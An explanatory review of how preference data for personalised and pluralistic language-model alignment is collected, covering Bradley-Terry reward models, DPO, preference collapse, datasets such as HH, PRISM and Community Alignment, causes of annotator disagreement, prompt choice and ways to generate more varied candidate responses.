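# Collecting conflicting preference feedback for personalised AI alignment

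## How human preferences train a model, and where disagreement is lost

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, first learns to continue text. It can then produce many different replies to the same question. In preference training, developers ask people, called annotators, to compare some of these replies, then adjust the model to make replies like the chosen ones more likely. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Most annotators are paid crowdworkers, though in some datasets another model makes the comparisons instead.

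Annotators often disagree. When a model explains a technical concept, for example, some people want a concise definition and others want a detailed account with examples (Gârbacea, 2026, *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*). Two annotators have conflicting preferences when they judge the same replies in opposite ways and neither is in error. Such conflict is common wherever researchers have looked for it. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis of two public datasets in which more than 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and fewer than a quarter of those cases were due to simple annotation error.

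### From a comparison to a trained model

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical collection procedure, used to build the HH ("helpful and harmless") dataset at the AI company Anthropic. A crowdworker types a message (the prompt), sees two candidate responses and picks the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continues from there. Each pick is one comparison. In the harmlessness half of the data, workers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the worse response.

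A comparison gives only an order, and training needs a number. So developers usually fit a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. The link between scores and choices is almost always the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. If the scores are equal, there is an even chance that an annotator prefers A, and if A scores 2 points higher, the chance is about 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of $-\log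 \sigma(r(x,\text{chosen}) - r(x,\text{rejected}))$ over the dataset.

In the last step, the language model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to get higher scores. A penalty discourages the language model from moving too far from the starting model (the reference model). The penalty is the KL divergence, which measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, multiplied by a strength $\beta$. It keeps the language model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and preserves some variety in the answers.

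Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, gets to the same place without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a known result: the best possible model under the score-minus-penalty objective gives each response $y$ a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. Turned round, this expresses the score through the model's own probabilities: $r(x,y)$ equals $\beta \log (\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, where only gaps count. Developers can therefore put the language model's probabilities straight into the formula and train on the comparisons directly. This saves a good deal of machinery, but DPO and its relatives still assume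 one score for everybody, as *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) notes.

### One score for two kinds of reader

Suppose 100 annotators compare a short answer with a detailed one, and 70 prefer the short answer. Let $d$ be the score of the short answer minus the score of the detailed one. The fitted $d$ maximises $70 \log \sigma(d) + 30 \log(1 - \sigma(d))$, which happens when $\sigma(d) = 0.7$. So $d = \ln(0.7/0.3)$, about 0.85.

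The reward model now describes the group accurately, since it predicts that 70% of annotators will choose the short answer. But when a language model maximises the score, it gives everyone the higher-scoring short answer, including the 30 people who asked for something else. It would do the same if the scores differed by only 0.01.

The penalty softens this by an amount that depends on $\beta$. For two outcomes, *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives the trained model's probability for a response as proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}$, where $p$ is the share of people who prefer it. If the starting model gives each answer half the time, the 70/30 case works out as follows.

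| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Short answer | Detailed answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | about 1 in 4,800 |
| no penalty | 100% | never |

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states the result in the bottom row as a theorem and calls it preference collapse. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) uses the same term for a collapse that comes from the starting model and can override the majority's preference. For example, if 70% of annotators prefer the detailed answer but the starting model gives it only 1% of the time, the trained model gives it about 2% of the time with $\beta = 1$.

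With $\beta = 1$ and an even-handed starting model, the answers come out in the proportions people want, but the answer a person gets doesn't depend on who is asking. Everyone gets the detailed answer three times in ten, whether or not they like detail. On average, 58 of the 100 people get the answer they prefer, which is worse than the 70 who would get it if the model always gave the short one.

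The fitted gap also doesn't show whether annotators were evenly split or indifferent. If nobody cares which of two synonyms appears in a sentence, the gap is zero, and it is also zero if half the annotators strongly want a religious answer and the other half strongly want a secular one. According to *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026), the usual practice of fitting a single Bradley-Terry model treats both cases as noise around an agreed ranking. Gârbacea's claim that an aggregated reward model cannot distinguish unanimous agreement from an even split goes too far for the Bradley-Terry model, because unanimity produces a wide gap and an even split produces a gap of zero.

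### What personalised alignment asks for

Personalised alignment makes the score depend on the user as well. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines the reward as $r(x, y, u)$, with the user $u$ as a third input. The aim is a model whose responses score highest for each user separately. In the running example, 70 people get the short answer and 30 get the detailed one, so all 100 are content. But one person rarely gives enough feedback to learn from, so many methods pool feedback from users who seem to want similar things.

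Pooling can easily shift the aim from serving individuals to serving groups. If the 100 annotators belong to two professions of equal size, and 60% of one and 80% of the other prefer the short answer, a model that learns each profession's majority preference gives the short answer to both. The 30 people who wanted detail are no better off. Group averages help only to the extent that the disagreement is between groups rather than within them.

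A third aim is to match the spread of opinion in a population. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, named this distributional pluralism, in which the model gives each answer as often as the population would. It is the right target for a model that simulates a survey. They distinguish it from steerable pluralism, in which a model faithfully takes on a perspective that someone specifies, and Overton pluralism, in which it presents the whole range of reasonable answers. Pluralistic alignment is the umbrella term, and whether it includes personalisation is partly a matter of taste. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes personalisation as steerable pluralism, while Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat it as a related but separate topic.

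Wu and Bodhwani point out that success at one of these aims does not guarantee success at another. They imagine two groups of equal size, one in which 80% choose option A and one in which 20% do. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still predicts the overall figure of 50% correctly. Likewise, a model can predict one user's choices very well and reveal nothing about the population.

Gârbacea calls personalisation a Pareto improvement, meaning that some people gain and nobody loses. When some users want short answers and others want detailed ones, this is true as long as the system correctly identifies which users want which. If it guesses wrong, somebody who wanted one line gets a long answer. There are also some disagreements that a developer should not reproduce at all. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the population believes, which a model should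 be able to recognise but should not assert in half its answers. Gârbacea accepts such a limit and proposes personalisation within safety rules that are the same for every user, partly because a system that adapts to each person can also trap people in filter bubbles or manipulate them.

### What a preference record can hold

None of these aims can be achieved unless the data contain the disagreement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the usual record as containing only the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response. A fuller record would add an annotator ID, a profile of the annotator, the reasons for the choice and the time it took.

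Two datasets go well beyond the minimum. For *The PRISM Alignment Project*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries fill in a survey about themselves and then rate responses in 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) present Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

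| Field | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Annotator's own | Annotator's own | Some from a fixed list, the rest the annotator's own |
| Candidate responses | Two | Up to four at first, then two | Four |
| Judgement | Choice of one | Score from 1 to 100 for each response | Choice of one |
| Annotator identifier | Not in the release | Yes | Yes |
| Profile | Not in the release | Demographics, values, wishes for how a model should behave | Demographics |
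| Reasons | None | Written feedback on each conversation | Written explanation for 44% of comparisons |
| Annotators per prompt | One | One | At least ten on 2,582 prompts |

HH lost some information before anyone trained a model on it. Workers could indicate how strongly they preferred a response, but Bai and colleagues used these ratings only to drop the weakest preferences. They counted the rest equally, so a slight preference for brevity weighed as much as a real need for detail. When the team reviewed its workforce, roughly 20 workers had produced about 80% of the data. The team later found that its own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. We can't tell from the public data whether this disagreement came from carelessness or a difference in taste, because there are no identifiers linking each person's choices.

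*MixDPO* (2026), which puts the HH pool at about 115 people, treats the dataset as a relatively homogeneous comparison case. That is fair as a description of the variation one can observe, but it doesn't show that those 115 people agreed with each other. Each prompt had only one annotator, so HH has no two judgements of the same pair to compare. Fitting the reward model, rather than a majority vote, averaged different people's judgements across similar prompts.

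Sometimes the missing data was collected but not released. The first version of HelpSteer2, one of the two datasets with measured disagreement, gave only the mean of five annotators' scores. According to Xu and colleagues, a later update added the individual scores.

The most obvious omission from the three-item record is the time each choice took, which would be easy to log. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* models a choice as evidence that builds up until it reaches a threshold, so strong preferences tend to produce quick decisions. The model reduces to Bradley-Terry if the times are discarded, but keeping them allows a developer to correctly estimate the average preference of a mixed pool of anonymous annotators. This is still only the average, so a developer who wants to know which person prefers what also needs the identifiers.

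### The choices that decide whether conflict survives

A conflict can drop out of the data at any of the following points, and a later step can seldom restore it.

1. The prompts. Kirk and colleagues contrast a question about the capital of France with one about the morality of abortion, and only the second gives people much to disagree about.
2. The candidate responses. If a grieving user's message brings back two secular replies, an annotator who wanted a religious one has no way to show it.
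3. The annotators: whom the developers recruit, and what they write down about each person.
4. The form of the judgement, which may be a choice, a score, a written reason or some mixture.
5. The number of judgements per person and per prompt. The median annotator completed 6 conversations in PRISM and 26 in Community Alignment. Overlap, where several annotators judge the same prompt and the same candidate responses, is a separate decision and competes for the same budget.
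6. The use of simulated annotators, or of people who judge by a criterion that the developers assign to them.
7. The quality checks, which have to remove careless clicks and answers from people with no real opinion, and leave sincere minority views alone.
8. The treatment of the labels in training, where developers either merge them, for example by majority vote, or keep them apart.

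## What people disagree about, and choosing prompts that show it

In ordinary preference data, annotators disagree about which response is better on roughly a quarter or more of the pairs. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025; a different team from Community Alignment's) counted such pairs in two datasets whose prompts come mainly from real conversations with chatbots. Preferences diverged on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Pooling the two gives about 31%, consistent with the figure of more than 30% that Xu and colleagues cite.

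### How the definition sets the rate

Four annotators judged each of MultiPref's roughly 10,000 response pairs, choosing the better response or a tie and marking each preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each response separately from 1 to 5. Zhang, Wang and colleagues converted these scores into preferences by taking the difference between them, with one point counting as a slight preference and more than one as significant. They counted a pair as diverging if its annotators disagreed about which response was better, but excluded pairs where every annotator had called a tie or had only a slight preference.

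They also made a stricter count, of pairs where some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other. This was 11% for MultiPref and 15% for HelpSteer2, so MultiPref has more disagreement on the first count but less on the second. One possible reason is that HelpSteer2's annotators only had to give scores two points apart, which may be easier than saying that one response is significantly better.

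Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report a much higher figure in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses on five qualities, including toxicity and helpfulness, and found disagreement in 85.3% of cases. But they counted any difference on a five-point scale as disagreement, even a 4 and a 5. Each response had 3.1 raters on average, and three people choosing ratings at random would differ 96% of the time.

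More importantly, nobody in that study chose between two responses. Suppose one person gives response A a 5 and response B a 3, while another gives them a 4 and a 2. They differ on both ratings, but both prefer A. The 85.3% is therefore weak evidence of how often preferences conflict.

The number of annotators matters too. If 80% of people prefer A to B, two annotators will disagree 32% of the time. With four annotators, there is a 59% chance that at least one of them breaks ranks, and with ten it is 89%. The population is equally divided in every case. A safer figure for comparing datasets is the chance that two annotators picked at random disagree. If $k$ of $n$ annotators prefer A and the rest prefer B, it is

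$$\frac{k(n-k)}{n(n-1)/2}$$

for that pair, and averaging over all pairs gives a rate that does not rise simply because more people took part. Anyone with the individual labels can compute it. The comparison still needs the same treatment of ties and slight preferences on both sides, and even then a difference may come from the prompts or the responses instead of the people.

### Ten causes of disagreement

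Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories in four classes.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
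| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | One refusal or another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken output | 14% | 24% |

A pair can have several causes, so each column adds up to about 160%.

The request "Pretend you are a postgresql server" is underspecified. One response described itself as a robust and scalable database server, and the other printed a command prompt and waited for input. Annotators disagreed over verbosity when a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift and got one answer of 356 words and one of 53. In the refusals class, a user wanted ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government, and one response refused while the other complied. In the example for errors, a user asked a number theory question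 about finding a generator of a multiplicative group, and one response wrongly recommended the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers.

The errors class covers mistakes in the responses, which an annotator may have missed or may have noticed and thought minor. So the figures of 14% and 24% don't measure annotator error, although Xu and colleagues' summary makes it sound as if they do. The taxonomy has no category for careless clicks. If someone clicked at random on the necklace question, the pair would probably end up under verbosity, because length is the most obvious difference between the responses. The researchers inferred the causes from the examples, and when three of them independently labelled the same new pairs, their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of about 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

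There is a little evidence that careless reading is not the main cause of disagreement. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used mouse movements to track annotators' reading and found no link between reading less of a response and disagreeing more. The paper still describes it as difficult to separate differing opinions from low confidence and inconsistent work.

The two zeros in the HelpSteer2 column are probably due to its prompts. MultiPref took some of its prompts from the harmlessness half of HH, which contains provocative requests. Without such requests, there are few refusals for annotators to disagree about.

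### Which disagreements a personalised model can use

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) divides disagreement into noise, which comes from mistakes and unclear guidelines, and signal, which arises when a task makes people draw on their own beliefs and experience. For personalisation, it helps to ask more specifically whether a person's choice on one prompt helps predict their choice on the next. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) similarly separates systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation, which it can't.

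Disagreements of taste pass this test most easily. Someone who wants a short answer about necklaces probably wants a short answer about restaurants too, so a model can learn a lot from a few comparisons. Preferences for format or tone should also carry over between topics. Preferences for complexity are harder to predict because they depend on what the person already knows. A nurse may want a technical answer about drug interactions and a simple one about Schrödinger's cat, so a model that learned a single level of difficulty for that user would get one of them wrong.

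Disagreements of value also reflect something lasting about a person, but fewer prompts bring them out, and a developer may not want to act on all of them. The common safety rules that Gârbacea would apply to every user should settle whether a chatbot helps with a dangerous request. There is more room to personalise in the category where both responses refuse or push back. In MultiPref, one response to a question about why Latinos are privileged said that all people can experience both privilege and oppression, while the other apologised and said that the assumption was wrong. A developer could apply the same policy on loaded questions to everyone and still give each user the manner they prefer.

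In disagreements of interpretation, annotators want different things because they understood the request differently. In the database example, a clearer prompt such as "reply only with what the terminal would print" would leave little to disagree about. A deployed chatbot can't rewrite its users' requests, but it can ask what they meant or answer several interpretations at once.

Sometimes different people read the same question differently. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of feedback from Malaysians, uses the example of when the country became independent. One answer is 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and the other is 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. If people from Sabah tend to think of 1963, a more precise question would remove the disagreement, but it would also prevent a personalised model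 from learning about that tendency. In this case, though, a response that gives both dates might satisfy everyone and make personalisation unnecessary.

The remaining disagreements involve errors. If an annotator prefers the incorrect Sieve of Eratosthenes answer because it looks convincing, the model should not learn to give that person false answers. The remedy is a better check or a more expert annotator. Another annotator may notice the mistake but forgive it because the rest of the answer is useful. That is a real preference, but the data records both choices the same way.

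*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) matches problems in annotation in general to remedies. It separates ambiguity, where the instructions tell annotators too little, from impossibility, where the item lacks the necessary information. If annotators disagree because nobody told them whether "helpful" includes "polite", the team should rewrite the instructions. The database prompt is closer to impossibility, and the team should repair it or drop it. Mistaking these problems for bad work can cost annotators their pay. Harvey and colleagues cite a study of managers who refused to pay large numbers of annotators because agreement was low, when the task was more likely at fault.

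One of their remedies doesn't suit personalised alignment. For subjectivity, where the label depends on an annotator's own values or opinions, they suggest better instructions and a refined labelling scheme. That makes sense if the team wants everyone to apply one definition of toxicity. In personalised alignment, though, the team wants to know what each person prefers, and stricter instructions would teach annotators to hide their preferences.

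### PRISM's three kinds of conversation

After deciding which disagreements to collect, a developer has to choose prompts that will bring them out. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues let participants write their own prompts but steered the subject. They asked each person for six conversations, two of each of three types, and the person chose the type before writing the first message.

| Type | What the participant should talk about | Topics that it made more common |
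|---|---|---|
| Unguided | Anything | Popular culture, recipes, travel |
| Values-guided | Something important to them or that represents their values | Relationships, job search, religion |
| Controversy-guided | Something on which people in their community, culture or country would disagree | Gender and LGBTQ+ identity, the Israel–Palestine conflict, abortion |

The topics come from automatically grouping the opening prompts by meaning, which put 70% of them into 22 clusters and left the rest unassigned. Climate change was the only topic with no significant link to conversation type. Kirk and colleagues collected the data in November and December 2023, a few weeks into the war in Gaza, so the same instructions would probably produce a different list of topics today.

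Participants' identity had less effect on what they talked about. For each topic, Kirk and colleagues estimated how gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth changed the probability of raising it, holding conversation type constant. Of 638 such effects, 73 (11%) were significant at the 1% level. Chance would produce about six, so identity does play a part. For example, older people asked more about elections and travel, and participants from almost every other region asked about abortion less than Americans did. But most topics attracted people from a wide range of groups. The number of significant effects is also a poor guide to their size, and some groups were too small or too lopsided to interpret. For example, 94% of the participants from the Middle East came from Israel.

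Identity is only weakly linked to topic, so different people do ask about the same things, which helps researchers study disagreement. Fourteen participants opened with "Does God exist?" or a near copy, and half of them were religious. Their scores for the responses varied widely. Kirk and colleagues take this as evidence that people differ even when the prompt is the same, but these participants saw responses from different, randomly chosen models. Some of the variation may come from the responses themselves, and none of it is strictly a conflict over the same responses.

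### Fixed prompts and prompts that annotators write

PRISM did not give its participants a list of prompts, so it had to rely on participants happening to write similar openings. The three largest groups of near-identical openings are all greetings, led by 60 versions of "Hello". Ali and colleagues instead showed people of every background the same set of prompts and responses, so a difference between men's and women's ratings could not come from men and women asking about different things.

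When annotators write their own prompts, it is hard to separate the effect of who is asking from the effect of what they ask. Imagine a dataset in which only religious people write about prayer, and they all choose devotional responses, while everyone else writes about cooking. A reward model could fit these choices perfectly without any information about the users, by learning that questions about prayer call for devotional answers. The data would show no conflict, and the model would fail only later, when an atheist asked about prayer for a school essay and got a devotional answer. PRISM's mixed topics make this problem less severe but don't remove it. Kirk and colleagues say they plan to have several participants rate the same fixed material in a future version.

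Prompts that participants write themselves have advantages, however. People know what they meant by their own question and whether the answer helped. Someone who has never owned a dog must imagine wanting advice when given a fixed prompt about training one, and may have no real preference between the answers. A fixed list can also cover only the disagreements its writers thought of.

In Community Alignment, Zhang, Milli and colleagues used fixed prompts to measure how much preferences vary on the same prompt, and annotators' own prompts to cover more of what people use chatbots for. Each conversation runs for two to four turns, and the annotator writes every prompt after the first. Two people who start from the same prompt may soon be having different conversations, so the planned overlap is in the first turn. A developer who wanted to study disagreement late in a conversation would have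 to fix the earlier turns as well.

In the Malaysian study, Chua and colleagues reduced the influence of their own assumptions in another way, by basing their prompts on online discussion. They gathered 692,919 short passages from the forum Lowyat.net, Reddit, Threads and YouTube podcasts. They identified 150 topics in culture, language and local policy, and built 20 personas, or invented profiles, from how people talked about them. A language model used this material to write 371 prompts. Four team members removed prompts whose scenario made no sense, because disagreement about a contradictory story would be of no interest. The team also kept only prompts that all three assigned participants had judged, which left 107.

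This gives fixed prompts with local subjects, such as whether a private company should use Malay or how to interpret a village proverb. But people behave differently in a forum than in a chat with an AI system. The personas include an "Outraged Citizen", a "Cynical Watchdog" and an "Angry Nationalist", and only a few of the 20 are calm. The prompts are a good sample of what Malaysians argue about online, which may be quite different from what they ask a chatbot. The team also assigned prompts to participants at random, so a question about Sabah could go to three people with no connection to it. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that this could hide disagreement.

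### Whether controversial prompts exaggerate conflict

One objection to choosing prompts that provoke disagreement is that the data make people seem more divided than they are in everyday use. PRISM deliberately oversampled subjects on which people clash. Ali and colleagues took their gender-related prompts from collections designed to expose bias or provoke harmful output, and had a model without safety filters answer them. We can't use either dataset to estimate how often users of an ordinary chatbot want different things.

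Oversampling controversial prompts can make the overall disagreement rate much higher than it would be in real use. Suppose annotators disagree on 60% of controversial prompts and 30% of others. In a dataset with equal numbers of each, they would disagree on 45% of prompts. If only 5% of real requests are controversial, they would disagree on 31.5% of those requests overall.

Controversy also changes which model seems best. In PRISM, the small open model zephyr-7b ranked high in controversy-guided conversations and low in unguided ones, while claude-2 did the opposite. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than in Chatbot Arena, a public ranking with more questions about coding and other practical tasks. Kirk and colleagues suggest that differences in topics, participants and incentives could explain this. Refusing to answer lowered a response's score by about 9 points out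 of 100 on average, so ratings on controversial prompts partly reflect how people feel about refusals.

Still, people also disagree about responses to ordinary requests. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 rely mainly on real requests, and annotators disagreed on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Disagreements about ordinary requests are most often about length and format, and PRISM is poorly suited to studying length because its models were instructed to keep every response to 50 words or fewer. A developer who trained a model only on PRISM would learn a fair amount about how users want a chatbot to discuss abortion, but very little about the most common disagreement in the other two datasets.

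Value conflicts can appear in everyday requests as well. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries using 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for writing help or travel recommendations. Each person saw 20 of the prompts and, for each one, chose among four responses, three of which the researchers had prepared to reflect different values. Most people's choices averaged out near the middle, but in every country a substantial share leaned clearly towards traditional or secular values, and towards security or self-expression. Some of this spread is chance, because each person made only a small number of choices. The researchers also made the responses differ in values, so the survey shows that ordinary prompts can bring out such conflicts, but not how often users run into them.

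It makes sense to collect both controversial and ordinary prompts, record which is which, and report them separately, as PRISM's three types allow. Controversial prompts are an efficient way to learn about people's values, but estimates for ordinary use should come from ordinary requests or from a mixture reweighted to match them.

A developer can also use a model to find divisive prompts instead of guessing from the topic. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a model on HelpSteer2 to predict the full spread of scores that annotators would give a response. They then ran it on five language models' responses to the prompts in WildBench, a test set drawn from real conversations. They ranked a prompt as divisive if its responses seemed likely to get both 1s and 5s. Of the 50 highest-ranked prompts, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and 8 were underspecified. The researchers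 wanted to remove such prompts from the test set, but the same ranking could help someone choose prompts for collecting disagreement. The model is a rough filter, because when given one pair on which annotators diverged and one on which they agreed, it identifies the diverging pair about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

It can also rank a prompt using only the responses available. One of the three prompts it ranked least divisive is a message from a 20-year-old who hates university and is afraid to tell a strict father. Two of the responses encouraged the student to think about personal interests and goals. A response that put duty to the family first might have divided annotators sharply.

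## Generating candidate responses that differ enough to choose between

Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a grieving user who wants a religious reply but gets only secular ones. A religious annotator who sees four secular replies can only pick the best of them, and is then recorded as a religious person choosing a secular answer. Wu and Bodhwani likewise warn against treating observed choices as a population's true preferences, because people can't choose a viewpoint that isn't among the candidates.

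Recruiting more annotators doesn't fix this. Suppose a user's score for a response $y$ includes a term $w\,v(y)$, where $v(y)$ measures how religious the response is and $w$ measures how much the user wants that. The Bradley-Terry model predicts choices only from score differences, so $w$ affects the choice between A and B only through $w\,(v(A)-v(B))$. When both responses are equally secular, this term is zero for any $w$, so $w$ is not identifiable, meaning that no amount of such data would determine it.

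A bigger contrast helps, up to a point. The information that one comparison gives about $w$ is

$$(v(A)-v(B))^2\;p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the chance that the user picks A. If the responses are nearly alike, the first factor is tiny. If they are very far apart, the choice is a foregone conclusion and $p(1-p)$ is tiny, so the comparison shows which side the user is on but hardly how strongly. The product peaks when the user would pick their favourite about 92% of the time. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), which trains models to explain labels in the manner of a particular annotator, also suggests using contrasts of middling size, though it leaves the idea for later work.

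### The five-country survey

To test whether ordinary candidate responses leave out answers people want, Zhang, Milli and colleagues compared people's choices with models' answers to the same prompts. They placed both on two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey.

| Scored 0 | Scored 1 |
|---|---|
| Traditional: religion, ties between parents and children, deference to authority, national pride | Secular-rational: reason, individual choice, acceptance of social change |
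| Survival: economic and physical security, with little trust or tolerance of outsiders | Self-expression: the environment, gender equality, acceptance of foreigners and LGBTQ+ people, a say in decisions |

The team first ran a smaller study of about 200 people in each country, who judged prepared responses and wrote their own. These two dimensions distinguished people's preferences best out of the four that the researchers took from earlier literature. The other two were individualism versus collectivism and views on gender roles.

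The main survey had 15,000 participants and used 60 everyday prompts, such as "Who were the Normans?" and a request for a funny wedding toast. The polling company YouGov recruited equal numbers in each country, with samples representative by age, gender, education and region. Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote the four responses to each prompt. The researchers picked three of them by hand, one from each end of a dimension and one balanced answer, which scored 0.5. The fourth was the model's default answer. About 42 of the 60 response sets varied on the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions. Each person's position was the average score of the responses they chose.

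The disagreement was among people within each country, and the spread of positions looked similar in all five. Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions separate countries in surveys about God, abortion or national pride, but they did not separate them for everyday chatbot requests.

The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts, 20 times each. A judge built on OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced one and decided which was more secular-rational, or which expressed more self-expression values. The judge matched the researchers' labels 80–84% of the time on the first dimension and 88–91% on the second. In English, nearly every model leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values. For example, when asked to introduce a paper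 on Wikipedia, a small Llama model wrote about civic engagement and inclusivity in English, but about free access and saving time in Hindi.

### Where the figure of 41% comes from

Zhang, Milli and colleagues report that the models' English answers align with only 41% of human preferences. This figure is the share of people who scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each of two dimensions. If both minimums were 0.6, someone with scores of 0.7 and 0.8 would count as aligned, but someone with 0.7 and 0.5 would not. A person with 1.0 on both would count even if no model scored that high. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often models give the preferred answer.

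The human scores also leave out every choice of the default answer, which people picked 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. The researchers had a fair reason to exclude these choices, because the default usually shared its values with one of the prepared answers, which gave one side two of the four options. But this also removes the cases in which people were content with what a model already says. Including them shifts the scores towards self-expression, though many people in every country still end up on the survival side.

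Removing the defaults leaves only a few choices per person. An American saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions and had five or six usable choices, or about three per dimension if the prompts were evenly split. With three choices, someone who picked at random among the three prepared answers would average 0.17 or less, or 0.83 or more, about 30% of the time. Each model's score on a dimension is an average over about 21 prompts. People's scores are therefore more widely scattered than the models' partly because fewer answers went into each one.

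The judge also distorts the results because it almost always picks a side, so an answer only slightly more secular than the balanced one gets the same score as a strongly secular one. These distortions don't explain why nearly all the models lean the same way, but 41% is only a rough figure.

A simpler measure, and a more useful one for someone collecting data, is how often a set of four answers from one model contains at least one that expresses a given value. Zhang, Milli and colleagues measured this using temperature sampling, which draws each answer independently, with some randomness in word choice. Averaged over the models, 15% of sets contained a traditional answer and 30% contained a survival answer. Raising the temperature, which increases the randomness, did not reliably help. Even at the high temperature, GPT-4o's four answers to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" all began "Of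 course!" and asked in some form what was on the user's mind.

### Other evidence that models repeat themselves

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found similar repetition without using value dimensions. They drew 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and measured similarity with embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers was above 0.8, where 1 is identical. Answers from different models were also similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of the Qwen model produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

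These numbers need a better baseline than the one Jiang and colleagues gave, the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured the similarity of pairs of answers that express different ideas in response to the same prompt, and found that 20–32% of them scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so this baseline leaves some of the repetition unexplained. Nobody has yet collected human answers to the same prompts for comparison.

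Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time. About 80% of the answers compared it to a river, and the rest included comparisons to a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier. This matters for collecting preferences because it suggests that the models can already produce less common answers. The researchers found that changing the prompt reliably increased the measured diversity.

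### Negatively correlated sampling

Zhang, Milli and colleagues get more varied candidates by having one model write them together. In negatively correlated sampling, the presence of one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. Their version needs only a prompt:

1. The developer gives the model the user's message with an instruction to "generate four responses that represent diverse values" and to mark where each one starts.
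2. The model writes all four in one go. By the time it starts the second, the first is part of the text it is continuing, so it can avoid giving the same kind of answer again.
3. The developer splits the text at the marks and shows the annotator four separate responses.

Community Alignment also required each response to make sense by itself and not to start with a phrase like "As a X". In the first turn of each conversation, annotators saw three responses made this way and one default response. In later turns, all four were made this way.

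The instruction doesn't mention religion, tradition or security, but the share of sets with a traditional answer still rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer from 30% to 53%. For the procrastination message, GPT-4o now gave one answer in defence of taking a break and another suggesting five minutes of work.

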